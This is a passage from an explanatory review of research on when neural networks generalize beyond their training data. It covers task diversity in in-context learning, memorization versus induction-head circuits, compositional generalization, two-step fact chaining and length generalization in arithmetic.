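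The new tasks in these tests were outside the support of the training distribution, which could produce only the tasks in the set. But they came from the same normal distribution as the training tasks, and the training tasks surrounded them. A harder test leaves a whole region of tasks out of training.

### Leaving out part of the sphere

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained 12 transformers on tasks with ten coefficients whose squares add up to 1. Such tasks are points on the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. They trained each model only on tasks within a certain angle of one chosen point, a region called a cap. The caps ranged from 15° to 180°, measured from centre to edge, so a 90° cap is half the sphere and a 180° cap is all of it. They then tested each model on narrow bands of tasks at increasing distances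 from the centre, the farthest beginning at 175°, almost opposite the centre.

Models trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Those trained on wider caps did about equally well across the whole sphere. With noise of variance 0.25 added to the outputs, the threshold moved to about 135°. The cap widths were tested in steps of 15°, so the threshold moved by one step, and neither figure is precise.

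Networks with two, three and ten layers all had a threshold near 120°, as did networks trained on tasks with only three coefficients. The threshold therefore can't depend on a fixed share of the sphere being in the training data, because a 120° cap contains about 94% of the surface in ten dimensions but only 75% in three. The threshold does depend on the type of problem. It was about 135° for a classification task, and either 60° or 135° for small nonlinear functions, depending on how the researchers sampled the functions' parameters. Goddard and colleagues leave a theory of the transition to future work.

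Below the threshold, models trained on caps of 45° or more still had some success on the far side of the sphere, though a 45° cap covers less than 1% of the sphere in ten dimensions. When the input held only a few examples, models trained on narrow caps also predicted tasks inside the cap better than least squares did. Five examples cannot determine ten coefficients, but they can be enough if the coefficients are already known to lie in a small region.

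Goddard and colleagues also changed the size of the tasks. Halving every coefficient halves the outputs and moves the task inside the sphere. Models with caps of about 45° or more solved these smaller tasks, although every training task had size 1. They claim no such success for larger tasks, which typically produce larger outputs than those in training. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) reports that a 12-layer transformer trained on problems with 20 equations and five unknowns became much less accurate when the target values came from a different distribution. Gradient descent, a general method for such problems, remained accurate. A different type of network, applied repeatedly, had an error 10,000 times smaller than the transformer's on the unfamiliar targets, so architecture matters here as well as data.

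### Number and spread of tasks

The cap experiments so far varied the spread of the training tasks, while Raventós and colleagues varied their number. Goddard and colleagues varied both by training 480 models on 4 to 2,048 tasks from caps of every width. They counted a model as successful if its error was below 1% of the largest possible error, and found three outcomes.

| Training tasks | New tasks inside the cap | Tasks on the far side |
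|---|---|---|
| Too few | fails | fails |
| Many, from a narrow cap | succeeds | fails |
| Many, from a wide cap | succeeds | succeeds |

The number of tasks needed for success on the far side depended on the width of the cap, so neither the number of tasks nor the width has a single threshold that holds for every value of the other. The counts are not comparable with those of Raventós and colleagues, who looked for the point where more data begins to help, not the point where error reaches a fixed level.

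A different measure of spread is the span of the training tasks, which contains every task that one can make by scaling and adding them. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, studied linear attention trained on tasks from several flat subspaces, such as two perpendicular lines in a plane. They proved that, with long enough inputs, the trained model solves any task in the span, including tasks that training could never have produced. In the example, it would solve tasks anywhere in the plane, not only on the two lines. If the test tasks are tilted out of the span by an angle θ, the expected squared error is

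q × sin²θ + σ²,

where q is the number of dimensions in the span. Since q is also the error from always answering 0 (apart from noise), the model misses a quarter of the signal at 30° and all of it at 90°. Small GPT-2-style transformers behaved the same way in tests.

Span cannot fully explain when ordinary transformers extrapolate. Even a 15° cap contains ten independent directions, so it spans the entire space, yet models trained on such caps still failed elsewhere. One likely reason is that a narrow cap contains tasks on one side only, whereas the tasks of Kwon and colleagues were centred on zero and pointed both ways along every direction in each subspace, much like the all-directions condition for ReLU networks. Another is that a full transformer can learn a rule that works only inside the cap, while linear attention may be too simple to do so.

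### Why the best fit to the training tasks fails elsewhere

A Bayesian predictor starts with a probability for each possible task, called the prior, and multiplies it by how well the task explains the examples. If the prior contains only the training tasks, every other task has probability zero, and no evidence can change that. The memorizing predictor is a Bayesian predictor whose prior contains a finite list of tasks.

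Goddard and colleagues note that the optimal predictor for training tasks drawn from a cap can at best choose the task in the cap closest to the true one. If the cap extends 120° from its centre and the test task is 175° from the centre, the closest permitted task is 55° away. The average squared error is then 2 − 2 cos 55°, or about 0.85, only slightly below the error of 1 from always answering 0. The transformers trained on wide caps had much smaller errors on such test tasks, which was possible only because they had not learned the optimal predictor for their training distribution.

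Raventós and colleagues found the same trade-off. As the number of tasks grew, their transformer became better than the memorizing predictor on new tasks and slightly worse on the training tasks. To test whether the transformer was just remembering the training tasks imprecisely, they replaced each task in the memorizing predictor with a cloud of similar tasks and chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The transformer was still better. They concluded that Bayesian inference on the training distribution cannot explain in-context learning of new tasks.

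Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, object to calling this behaviour non-Bayesian. Ridge regression is the Bayesian answer under a wider prior, and a learner that favours simple solutions could have good reason to adopt it. In their model, a network's preference for memorizing after N training steps is

(constant × N^(1−α) × advantage in training loss) − extra complexity.

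Here α is a fitted number between 0 and 1. Memorizing gives a lower training loss, but a longer list of tasks takes more information to describe, so with many tasks the complexity penalty outweighs this advantage for longer. With three fitted constants, the model explained 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions for linear regression.

In both accounts, an optimal fit to the training tasks would fail on new ones. Wurgaft and colleagues add that one reason networks often don't reach that fit is their inductive bias towards simplicity. Without this bias, diverse data would not be enough for them to succeed on new tasks.

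### A shortcut and a copying circuit

*From Shortcut to Induction Head* traces the effect of diversity inside a very small transformer whose task is copying rather than regression. A special trigger word appears twice among random filler words, and the network has to repeat the word that followed the first trigger, which is the answer. In training, the number of filler words before the first trigger always equals the number between the answer and the second trigger. If there are three of each, the triggers are words 4 and 9, and the answer is word 5.

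Two methods give the right answer on every training sequence. An induction head finds the earlier trigger and copies the next word. A positional shortcut adds 1 to the position of the second trigger, halves the result, and copies the word at that position. When the second trigger is word 9, the shortcut copies word (9 + 1)/2 = 5. If a test sequence has one filler word before the first trigger and five after the answer, the second trigger is still word 9 but the answer is word 3, so the shortcut wrongly copies word 5.

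Training strengthens both methods, and the variety of filler lengths determines which becomes stronger. The shortcut needs a separate link between positions for each length, so varied lengths divide its training signal into many weak parts. The copying rule is the same for every length, so its signal adds up. The paper measures diversity by the ratio

R = (largest value of q/ℓ) / (sum of all values of q/ℓ),

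where ℓ is a filler length and q is the share of training sequences with that length. A lower ratio means more diversity. If every sequence has length 3, R is 1. If the lengths 3 to 8 are equally common, R is about 0.27. With two trigger words, the shortcut dominated in the first case and the copying rule in the second.

The paper proves that the network copies correctly on all permitted sequences when R is below one threshold, and fails on some when R is above another. Both thresholds are of order 1/n, where n is the number of different trigger words. More triggers make copying harder to learn because they divide the signal for it. Longer sequences lower R efficiently. If all lengths in a range are equally common, lowering R to 1/5 takes lengths 1 to 83 when the range starts at 1, but only 5 to 12 when it starts at 5.

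The proof covers a one-layer network that receives the previous word as part of its input and in which two sets of weights are each trained with a single large step. A three-layer transformer trained in the ordinary way also moved from the shortcut to copying as diversity increased, but less sharply. No one could have told from in-distribution accuracy which method a network had learned.

### Why the switch can be abrupt

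Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, explain the sharper switches as a competition between two circuits. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a set of Markov chains, which are random processes where the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. Each chain has its own table of these probabilities. One circuit identifies which training chain produced the sequence and retrieves its table. The other, an induction head, finds earlier occurrences of the current state and counts which states came next, which also works for new chains.

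Training on more chains slows memorization but barely changes how long the induction head takes to form. The network's prediction is roughly a weighted mixture of the predictions from the memorizing circuit and the induction head. Training increases the weight of whichever circuit is currently more accurate, which also speeds up that circuit's learning and slows the other's. A circuit that is slightly more accurate early on can therefore come to dominate, even if the other would eventually have been better.

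The switch came at about 94 chains. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on 94 chains, varying only the random starting weights. Some formed an induction head early, and the others still had none after 50,000 steps. An induction head forms suddenly because it needs two parts that are of little use without each other. The first layer has to attach the previous state to each position, and the second has to search these attached states for matches. The loss therefore stays almost flat while small statistical biases in the sequences slowly strengthen both parts. Once both are moderately strong, the loss drops steeply.

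Two interventions support this explanation. Slowing the induction head's learning roughly doubled the number of chains needed for generalization. Speeding up memorization by giving the network each chain's identity raised that number about tenfold. Neither intervention changed the chains' diversity, so a diversity threshold depends on how fast a particular network learns each solution as well as on the data.

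*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) gives further evidence that transformers use separate mechanisms for familiar and unfamiliar tasks. As the number of training tasks grew, the internal activity on unfamiliar tasks became nearly perpendicular to the directions that encode the training tasks. Correct predictions on these unfamiliar tasks depended on this separate activity.

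### Success on new tasks can be temporary

The induction head does not always last. When Gibson and colleagues trained networks on between about 94 and 7,000 chains, the networks first generalized to new chains and later memorized the training chains. The time before memorization grew rapidly as the number of chains approached 7,000. Above this estimated threshold, they expect the network never to memorize the chains, because it lacks the capacity to store and retrieve so many tables.

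Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, calculated when each solution appears in a similar problem. Each training document has a hidden topic, which is a list of probabilities for the words in a vocabulary. For a new topic, the best prediction for a word after t words is

(number of times the word has appeared + 1) / (t + vocabulary size).

The amount of data needed to learn this formula does not depend on the number of topics. Memorizing the topics requires about as many training words as there are probabilities to store. With 512 topics and a vocabulary of 32 words, that is 512 × 32 = 16,384 words, or 128 documents of 128 words each. With enough topics, a model therefore learns the general formula before it memorizes the topics. One-layer transformers followed both predictions. Around the predicted amount of training data, their error on familiar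 topics kept falling while their error on new topics rose steeply.

In-distribution accuracy is then a misleading guide, because an engineer who keeps the version with the lowest error on held-out documents from familiar topics will choose one that has lost the general solution. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that this loss is inevitable as the data grow, unless something limits the network's size or training. Such a limit would explain the 7,000-chain estimate.

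Raventós and colleagues' finding that more data helps above the threshold may hold only for the amounts they tried. In an experiment on estimating the mix of coloured balls in an urn, Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorizing even with many tasks. The time before memorizing took over grew faster than the number of tasks, and could become effectively infinite if the memorizing and generalizing solutions gave nearly the same answers. Widening part of the network made memorizing more likely. A developer who trains a larger model for longer might therefore need more diverse tasks to keep the model's ability to handle new ones.

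### From regression to language models

Researchers first identified induction heads in large language models. Gibson and colleagues note that others have proposed internal task representations, like the one in the memorizing circuit, as a second mechanism in those models. They also cite experiments on language models in which early layers gather information from the prompt and later layers use it to produce the answer.

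The thresholds are much harder to transfer to language models. Raventós and colleagues say it is unclear how to divide a large collection of text into tasks or measure their diversity. They suggest that a moderate number of tasks might still be enough for language models to solve many unfamiliar ones. Their evidence came from regression, however, and Kwon and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which in-context learning on language data succeeded mostly within the training distribution.

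The 120° result is also hard to apply beyond linear rules. The angle between two linear rules is a natural measure of how similar they are, but Goddard and colleagues acknowledge that it is less clear what to measure in more general problems. For example, there is no obvious angle between translating a sentence and summarizing it. Without a measure of similarity, a developer cannot check in advance whether the training text covers enough of the space of tasks.

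## New combinations of familiar parts

Coverage is easier to measure when a problem divides into parts that an experimenter can count. For example, a photograph shows an object from a viewpoint, and a delivery happens at some hour in some weather. If training covered every part but not every pairing, the missing pairings lie outside the support of the training distribution even though their parts are familiar. Compositional generalization means success on such combinations. Training can seldom cover them all, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. There are about 75 million ways to choose five parts from a hundred.

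In a simple test of new combinations, researchers took photographs of six kinds of toy vehicle from six directions. This gave a grid of 36 combinations, and they held out six, one from each row and column. They trained networks on some of the remaining combinations to name both the vehicle and the direction. Every training set had the same number of images, so sets with more combinations had fewer images of each.

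Training on more combinations substantially raised accuracy on unseen ones. It somewhat lowered accuracy on new images of familiar combinations, because the network had to learn more variety from the same number of images. The same happened with 15,000 rendered street scenes showing five car models from five ranges of angles. A developer who chose between these training sets by in-distribution accuracy would have picked one that led to lower accuracy on unseen combinations.

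Choosing an architecture by the same measure would also have led to the wrong choice. Two separate networks, one for the vehicle and one for the direction, did much better on unseen combinations than one network with shared layers, but the shared network was as good or slightly better on familiar combinations.

### More pictures or more pairings

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) control which combinations of two attributes, such as colour and shape, a network sees in training. Each attribute has n values, giving n² combinations, and each value appears in exactly k of the training combinations. With four colours, four shapes and k = 2, training covers 8 of the 16 combinations. Position and other unlabelled features also vary, so a single combination can supply thousands of different pictures.

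A standard image network trained from scratch with n = 3 and k = 2 was close to 100% accurate on the six combinations it had seen. On the other three, accuracy dropped by 27% to 95%, although in every dataset accuracy on at least one attribute dropped by only 3% to 17%. These figures may understate the drop, because the researchers kept whichever version of each network did best on the unseen combinations.

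With n = 3 and k = 1, drops of 60% to 80% remained even when the number of training images increased from 7,500 to 30,000, and to as many as 120,000 where the dataset had enough.

That was a hard test of whether more data helps, because when k = 1, each colour appears with only one shape. If every red picture shows a square and every square is red, a network can predict both labels from the shape alone and make no training errors. Training on a million more red squares would not teach the network that "red" refers to the colour.

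More pairings can reveal it, and accuracy on unseen combinations rose as k increased with n fixed. Accuracy also rose when the researchers added more colours and shapes and held out one combination per value, without enlarging the dataset. But this also raised the share of combinations in training (two thirds for three values, nine tenths for ten), so the second experiment can't separate the effect of more values from that of a larger share.

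### Features that add up

Inside the networks that succeeded, Uselis and colleagues found an additive representation. The internal features of a red square were roughly one list of numbers for "red" plus another for "square". When this holds exactly, familiar combinations determine new ones:

blue circle = blue square + red circle − red square.

They proved that if features are perfectly additive and the lists for different values are sufficiently independent, training on two combinations per value is enough for a simple classifier to get every unseen combination right. With ten colours and ten shapes, training on 20 of the 100 combinations would be enough.

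The trouble is that networks trained from scratch developed such features only after seeing most of the combinations.

| Share of combinations in training | Attributes recoverable from the features | Additive structure | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | under 80% | absent | chance |
| 25–75% | 100% | beginning | 60–80% |
| Over 75% | 100% | strong | over 90% on most datasets |

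To measure what information could be recovered from the network's features, the researchers fitted a new classifier to pictures of all the combinations, including those missing from training. So in the middle row, the features contained the right information, but the network's own classifier misclassified the unfamiliar combinations because it had learned only from familiar ones.

Pretraining supplies part of this structure. Uselis and colleagues took features from two large pretrained image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and used two combinations to estimate a list of numbers for each attribute value. With these lists, they identified some attributes in new combinations with over 90% accuracy. CLIP did best on colours and DINOv2 on shapes, but neither was nearly perfect on every attribute. Large datasets also have gaps. LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, has few or no examples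 of pairings such as "melted apple".

### Tasks built from modules

Needing three quarters of all combinations would be hopeless for problems with many parts. The required share can be far smaller, as Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) found in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They built each task from up to K of M modules, where a module is a table of weights. To make a task, they multiplied each chosen table by a strength between 0.5 and 1, added the results, and used the sum as the first layer of a small network:

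output = Ω × ReLU( (sum of strength × module) × x ).

Here x is a list of 16 input numbers, and Ω is a table of weights common to all tasks. A second, ordinary network received x and a description of the active modules, and had to learn to produce the output without seeing the tables. The researchers counted it a success if R² exceeded 0.95 on tasks held out from training.

The number of training tasks needed for success grew more slowly than the total number of tasks, so larger task families needed training on a smaller share of their tasks. The diversity thresholds in regression also grew far more slowly than the space of tasks. When tasks combined up to three of 16 modules, R² on held-out tasks was 1.00 if the description listed the modules or named them in a sentence, and 0.97 if the network had to infer the task from examples.

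Given enough training tasks, larger networks did consistently better. This is a little surprising, since a larger network also has more room to memorize. Redhardt and colleagues explain it with a theorem about how many neurons the general solution needs. To get within ε of the right output on every combination, a ReLU network needs a number of neurons proportional to

1/√ε + M.

The proof builds such a network. Its first layer adds up the active modules, which takes a number of neurons proportional to M. The next layers multiply this sum by the inputs. ReLU units cannot multiply exactly, but they can approximate a product because ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4 and a chain of short line segments can approximate a square. With s segments between 0 and 1, the error in the square is at most 1/(4s²), so 50 segments bring it down to 0.0001. The number of neurons needed for multiplication does not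 depend on the number of modules. Going from 16 modules to 32 therefore at most doubles the total neurons required, while the number of possible triples rises from 560 to 4,960. As modules are added, memorizing each triple separately soon takes more neurons than this network does.

The theorem shows only that the general solution exists. Redhardt and colleagues leave open when gradient descent is guaranteed to find it. The theorem also holds only for inputs within a fixed range, because the line segments become inaccurate outside it, as they did for x². A network could therefore combine modules correctly in new ways and still fail on larger inputs.

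In networks that generalized, a weighted sum of internal features could also recover which modules were active. The researchers fitted this sum on training tasks and checked it on held-out ones, a stricter test than fitting it on all combinations. A related measure was applied to four image generators given prompts such as "a panda with melon as eyes", and they succeeded more often on the kinds of prompt whose parts were easier to recover from their internal activity.

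### Why the combinations have to connect

The choice of combinations matters as well as their number. Training has compositional support if every module appears in at least one task. It has connected support if, in addition, the modules cannot be split into two groups that never share a task.

Five modules A, B, C, D and E make ten pairs. The sets {AB, AC, AD, AE} and {AB, CD, CE, DE} each contain four pairs and include all five modules. In the first set, every other module is paired with A, so all five are connected. In the second, no pair connects A or B to C, D or E.

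To see the harm in this, imagine that the tasks come from a network with two ReLU units whose outputs it adds together. Let the input be 1 and all strengths be 1. A contributes 3 to the first unit and B contributes −1 to it, so AB gives 2. C, D and E also act on a single unit, and C contributes −2. Is it the same unit as A's? For CD, CE and DE the answer makes no difference, because the two units are interchangeable. For AC it does:

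- if A and C share a unit, the output is ReLU(3 − 2) = 1;
- if they don't, it is ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) = 3.

A network could fit every example in the second set perfectly, but those examples don't show which is right. The first set provides that evidence because it pairs A with each of the other modules.

In some problems, even a connected set is not enough. If each pair's output were just the sum of two hidden numbers, the results AB = 3, AC = 4, AD = 5 and AE = 6 would fit both A = 1, B = 2, C = 3 and A = 0, B = 3, C = 4, so BC could be 5 or 7. Redhardt and colleagues avoid this ambiguity because their strengths vary, and weakening A alone shows how much A contributes.

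The positive guarantees apply to fewer kinds of learner than the negative one. *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally* (2024) proves that a learner can identify the modules from demonstrations, up to a linear transformation, without training on exponentially many combinations. The proof requires connected support and a learner with the same modular form as the source of the tasks. Redhardt and colleagues extend the negative result to learners of any kind, showing that without connected support, a perfect fit to the training tasks guarantees nothing about performance on the others. No theorem yet shows that connected support and a perfect fit are enough for an ordinary network to generalize to new combinations.

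In these experiments, leaving out a module damaged generalization, and so did splitting the modules into two groups. Having a few very common modules did no harm, but having a few very rare ones did, probably because a network can memorize the few tasks in which a rare module appears.

When picture features are additive, the training combinations must also be connected. Suppose two of four colours appear only with two of four shapes, and the other two colours appear only with the other two shapes. Each colour and shape then appears in two combinations, as the result of Uselis and colleagues requires. But a classifier could use the shape to tell which group a colour belongs to, and then make mistakes when a colour from one group appears with a shape from the other.

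A hundred modules form 4,950 possible pairs, but in principle 99 well-chosen pairs are enough to connect them all. Networks usually need more, because training must also favor the right rule over others that fit the same data.

### Right in training, wrong in combination

A network can be trained to add two numbers from −4 to 4 using every pair that contains a 0, so that 0 links all the numbers. In the theory presented in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2025), this network may answer 4.7 for 3 + 4 even though it gets every training example right.

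They analysed kernel models, in which the internal features stay fixed and training adjusts only the final weights. The infinitely wide networks discussed earlier behave this way. For an input with parts a and b, the output on a training example has the form

f₁(a) + f₂(b) + f₁₂(a, b).

The last term is a value for that exact pair. A new pair has no such value, so the model adds only the first two terms. But gradient descent spreads the answer over everything available, and some of it ends up in the pair term. On new pairs that portion goes missing. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak, and they proved that for a family of addition tasks it multiplies every new answer by

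m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S).

S is the share of the representation that encodes each part on its own, at most ½, and p is the number of values that are paired with everything during training. With S = 0.4 and p = 1, m is 0.67, which turns 7 into 4.7. With p = 4, m is 0.89 and the answer rises to 6.2. There is no loss only when S = ½, which means the features encode no pairs.

When image networks added pairs of pictured digits or objects, they shrank their answers on new pairs in much the same way. The shrinkage was usually smaller when the training data covered more rows and columns of the addition table.

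Other tasks are beyond a kernel model altogether. Suppose the question is whether two people are on the same team, Ann and Bob are on one team, and Dan and Eve are on the other. If all four pairings below are new, the model's scores satisfy

(Ann, Bob) + (Dan, Eve) = (Ann, Eve) + (Dan, Bob),

because both sides add up the same four values. The two correct pairings on the left therefore can't both score higher than the two wrong ones on the right, however many other pairs the model has seen. Ranking people by age is possible, since the difference between two ages is a sum of separate values.

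The theory also predicts shortcuts. In one task, a cue determines which of two features decides the category. When the researchers left out of the training data every case where the features disagreed in one particular way, the cue alone predicted two thirds of the training answers. Image networks scored worse than chance on the missing cases, but better than chance when fewer cases were missing.

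Networks that learn their own features may escape some of these limits, depending partly on how they are trained. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025) compared image generators trained on the same combinations of attributes. For faces, the generators were trained on four of the eight possible combinations of gender, hair colour and smile. A generator that predicts continuous values produced convincing faces for the other four, while one that picks from a fixed list of codes did poorly and sometimes produced badly distorted images.

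Farid and colleagues then changed one design choice at a time on simpler pictures. Switching the training objective from codes to continuous values improved generalization the most. When they dropped each attribute from the description 10% of the time during training, models typically failed to generalize to new combinations, even though the test descriptions were complete.

### Facts that a transformer can compare but not chain

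Two-step questions about facts show how specific such a failure can be. "Maria works for Brightwell" and "Brightwell is based in Leeds" together imply that Maria's employer is based in Leeds. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer to answer such questions without writing down the middle step.

The training data contained all 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented entities, with 20 random facts for each. It also contained many two-step examples, which chained two facts together, but none of these used a chosen 5% of the facts. One test used new two-step questions about the other 95%. A harder test used questions that chained facts from the 5%.

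After about 14,000 training steps, the transformer was over 99% accurate on its training data but had never answered more than 9.2% of the new questions in the first test correctly. The researchers kept training it, and after roughly 50 times as many steps, its accuracy on this test was almost perfect. This kind of delayed success is known as grokking. On the harder test, the transformer showed no sign of success even after 2 million steps.

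Here too, variety mattered more than quantity. The delay shrank as the ratio of two-step examples to single facts rose. At a ratio of 18 to 1, the transformer had already reached 96.7% accuracy on the first test by the time it had fitted its training data. Adding entities at a fixed ratio enlarged the dataset but changed neither the relative delay nor the failure on the harder test.

Wang and colleagues intervened on the transformer's internal activity to trace how it came to answer correctly. The lower layers look up the first fact and find Brightwell. The upper layers then look up where Brightwell is based, which requires their own copy of that second fact. Training creates this copy only for facts that appear as the second step of some training example. A fact that was set aside is stored only in the lower layers, where the second step can't use it.

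This also explains the long delay. At a ratio of 7.2, memorizing requires storing about 314,000 single-step and two-step facts, while the chaining solution needs at most two copies of the 40,000 single-step facts. Memorizing is quicker to learn, but weight decay slowly favours the solution that stores less.

With prolonged training, models did succeed at comparisons, such as which of two people is older, using facts that had appeared in training only on their own. A comparison also needs two look-ups, but neither depends on the other, so the same layers can do both from a single copy of the facts. Whether a model can combine such facts therefore depends on whether its architecture can reuse them where the problem needs them. To allow this reuse, Wang and colleagues suggest letting layers share memory, or passing information through the same layers repeatedly.

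### What substitution can reach

Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, ask how many examples a learner needs if it never works out the middle step and only notices which fragments are interchangeable. Suppose "Maria's employer" and "Tom's employer" lead to the same answers in questions about the city and the founding year. If training also gives the director of Maria's employer, the learner can give the same answer for Tom's. It can answer any question that a chain of such substitutions connects to a training example, but pattern matching in this sense doesn't help with other questions.

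One test of the idea used random two-step tasks over 50 symbols, where no other regularity could help. On questions that substitution could not answer, accuracy stayed at chance, about 2%, however long the transformers trained. With 5,000 examples, every substitution needed for the test questions was supported by at least one shared context, but the transformers learned reliably only when several contexts supported each substitution.

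If a learner requires k shared contexts before it treats two fragments as interchangeable, Chang and colleagues proved that the number of examples it needs for n symbols grows roughly as

n^(2.5 − 0.5/k).

For k = 2 the exponent is 2.25, and the measured value for their main transformer was 2.26. Doubling the number of symbols then requires almost five times as many examples, while the number of possible questions grows eightfold. With the transformer enlarged to 1.5 billion weights, the exponent was 2.28. These results are consistent, or nearly consistent, with the fixed ratio that Wang and colleagues found, because the number of single facts in this task grows as n², so the ratio of examples to facts has to rise only as about n^0.26.

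Substitution works badly when one part of the question matters twice. In a question about Tom's salary at his employer, for example, the second step depends on Tom as well as on the employer. Maria and Tom are then not interchangeable even if they work for the same firm, so a learner has to treat each person separately. In the ordinary two-step task with 50 symbols, transformers went from failure to complete success at around 20,000 examples. When one symbol was used twice, they had not fully succeeded even with 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible examples. One reached 96% only after 36,000 passes through the data, and it still had no common internal representation for the middle step.

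Training a transformer to write down the middle step reduced the data it needed. For three-step tasks, the exponent fell from 2.58 to 1.76. This training only partly solved the problem of the symbol used twice. Accuracy improved, but the internal representation of the middle step still depended partly on that symbol.

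## Inputs longer than any in training

Adding 20-digit numbers takes the same ten digits and the same carrying rule as adding 15-digit numbers. Only the length is new. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) trained T5, a pretrained transformer, on questions such as "What is 52 plus 148?". According to *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026), these models, which had 50 million to 3 billion weights, could not add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit sums. Neither larger models nor more examples produced a rule that worked at every length.

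How the numbers were written mattered even within the training range. After 1,000 training examples, a model with 220 million weights scored zero on sums of five or more digits in ordinary notation. With a place-value marker after each digit, it scored close to 100% up to 15 digits. One likely reason is that T5 splits ordinary numbers irregularly. For example, 132 might become "1" and "32" while 232 becomes "23" and "2". With enough training data, scores reached at least 97% in every notation, but the failure on longer numbers remained. Yang and colleagues do cite one successful extrapolation, from 30 digits to 60, and add that more data made little difference past a certain point.

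Researchers call success on longer inputs length generalization. The same problem arises with long documents and with reasoning chains longer than those in training.

### What made longer sums work

To write one digit of a sum, a network needs the two digits in that column and the carry. These have only 200 possible combinations, so the adding is easy to learn. The hard part is finding the right two digits. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024) tested models on numbers one digit longer than in training and found that the models often summed digits next to the correct ones.

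A transformer processes all of an input's symbols in parallel, so it usually needs a position encoding to represent where each symbol is. An absolute encoding gives every position its own label, so a network trained on short inputs has never used the labels of later positions. A relative encoding depends only on the distance between two symbols. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) reported that transformers with relative encodings, trained on five-digit addition, could add longer numbers, in tests that went up to 20 digits.

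Zhou, Alon and colleagues then went from 40 digits to 100, with over 98% accuracy in the best of ten runs. They changed four things:

- They wrote numbers backwards, units first. In ordinary order the first digit of the answer can depend on the last digits of the inputs, as in 381 + 619 = 1000. In reverse order each digit depends only on its own column and the step before.
- They labelled each column with a letter, called an index hint. In ordinary digit order, 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1, and a network can find matching digits by looking for the same letter.
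- They used FIRE, a relative encoding that learns how attention should vary with distance.
- During training they numbered the positions with random increasing values from a range larger than any test would need, so that longer inputs brought no unfamiliar values.

Without the index hints, every encoding that Zhou, Alon and colleagues tried failed on longer numbers. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, built the same kind of help into the network by marking each digit's place within its number. After a day of training on one GPU with numbers of up to 20 digits, their network reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums. Size had little to do with these successes, since the network of Zhou, Alon and colleagues had 25 million weights, fewer than the smallest T5.

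The success was fragile, though. Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained ten networks on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. All ten had a training loss close to zero and perfect accuracy on new sums of up to 40 digits, but on 100-digit sums some were nearly perfect and others much worse. Changing the order of the training data or stopping at a different training step had a similar effect. A developer could not have identified the best network from any measurement on sums of up to 40 digits.

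### Which tasks carry over

Addition is one of the harder cases. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained transformers from scratch on seven tasks, using a standard absolute encoding and none of the aids described above.

| Task | Example | Longest training input | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | 2, 5 → 2 3 4 5 | 50 | nearly perfect at 100 |
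| Find the most frequent symbol | a b b c b → b | 10 | about 50% at 60 |
| Copy, no symbol repeated | a c d b → a c d b | 40 | perfect at 50 |
| Sort | 4 12 3 7 → 3 4 7 12 | 35 | strong at 50 |
| Copy, only two symbols | a b a b a → a b a b a | various | fails |
| Add, in ordinary notation | 47 + 36 → 83 | various | chance, once 5 symbols longer |
| Parity: is the number of 1s even? | 0 1 1 0 → even | various | chance, once 5 symbols longer |

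An induction head can copy a string in which no symbol repeats, because the current symbol has only one earlier occurrence. If the string contains only a's and b's, there are many earlier a's, and the network has to do arithmetic on positions to find the one that corresponds to its present place in the copy.

When every training sequence had the same length, models could not count in longer sequences at all. Models trained on a wider range of lengths counted correctly further beyond that range.

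### Short programs as a predictor

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues explain the pattern with RASP, a programming language for describing what transformers can compute. Each line of a program corresponds to at most one layer. A line either changes every symbol separately or gathers information from earlier symbols, as attention does. Programs have no loops. Their version, RASP-L, removes operations that a transformer could represent but would struggle to learn. In RASP-L, numbers must be small integers, and a program may compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but not halve a position or subtract one from another.

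They conjecture that a transformer trained to near-perfect in-distribution accuracy is likely to succeed on longer inputs if

- one transformer can solve the task at every length,
- a short RASP-L program can express the solution, and
- the training data are diverse enough that no shorter program gives the right answers in training and wrong ones elsewhere.

The conjecture combines matching structure, coverage and in-distribution accuracy. The four tasks that generalized to longer inputs have short RASP-L programs, and the researchers could not write such a program for the other three.

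A rule fitted to seven known results would prove little, so the researchers also used it to predict the effect of changes. Parity needs a running tally, and a transformer cannot loop through the input to keep one. If the network writes the tally down after every 1, each step needs only a short program. With this format and index hints, most runs trained on lengths above 35 were perfect at length 50. For the task of finding the most frequent symbol, the researchers designed intermediate steps that look natural to a person but need a longer program, and accuracy fell, as the conjecture predicted.

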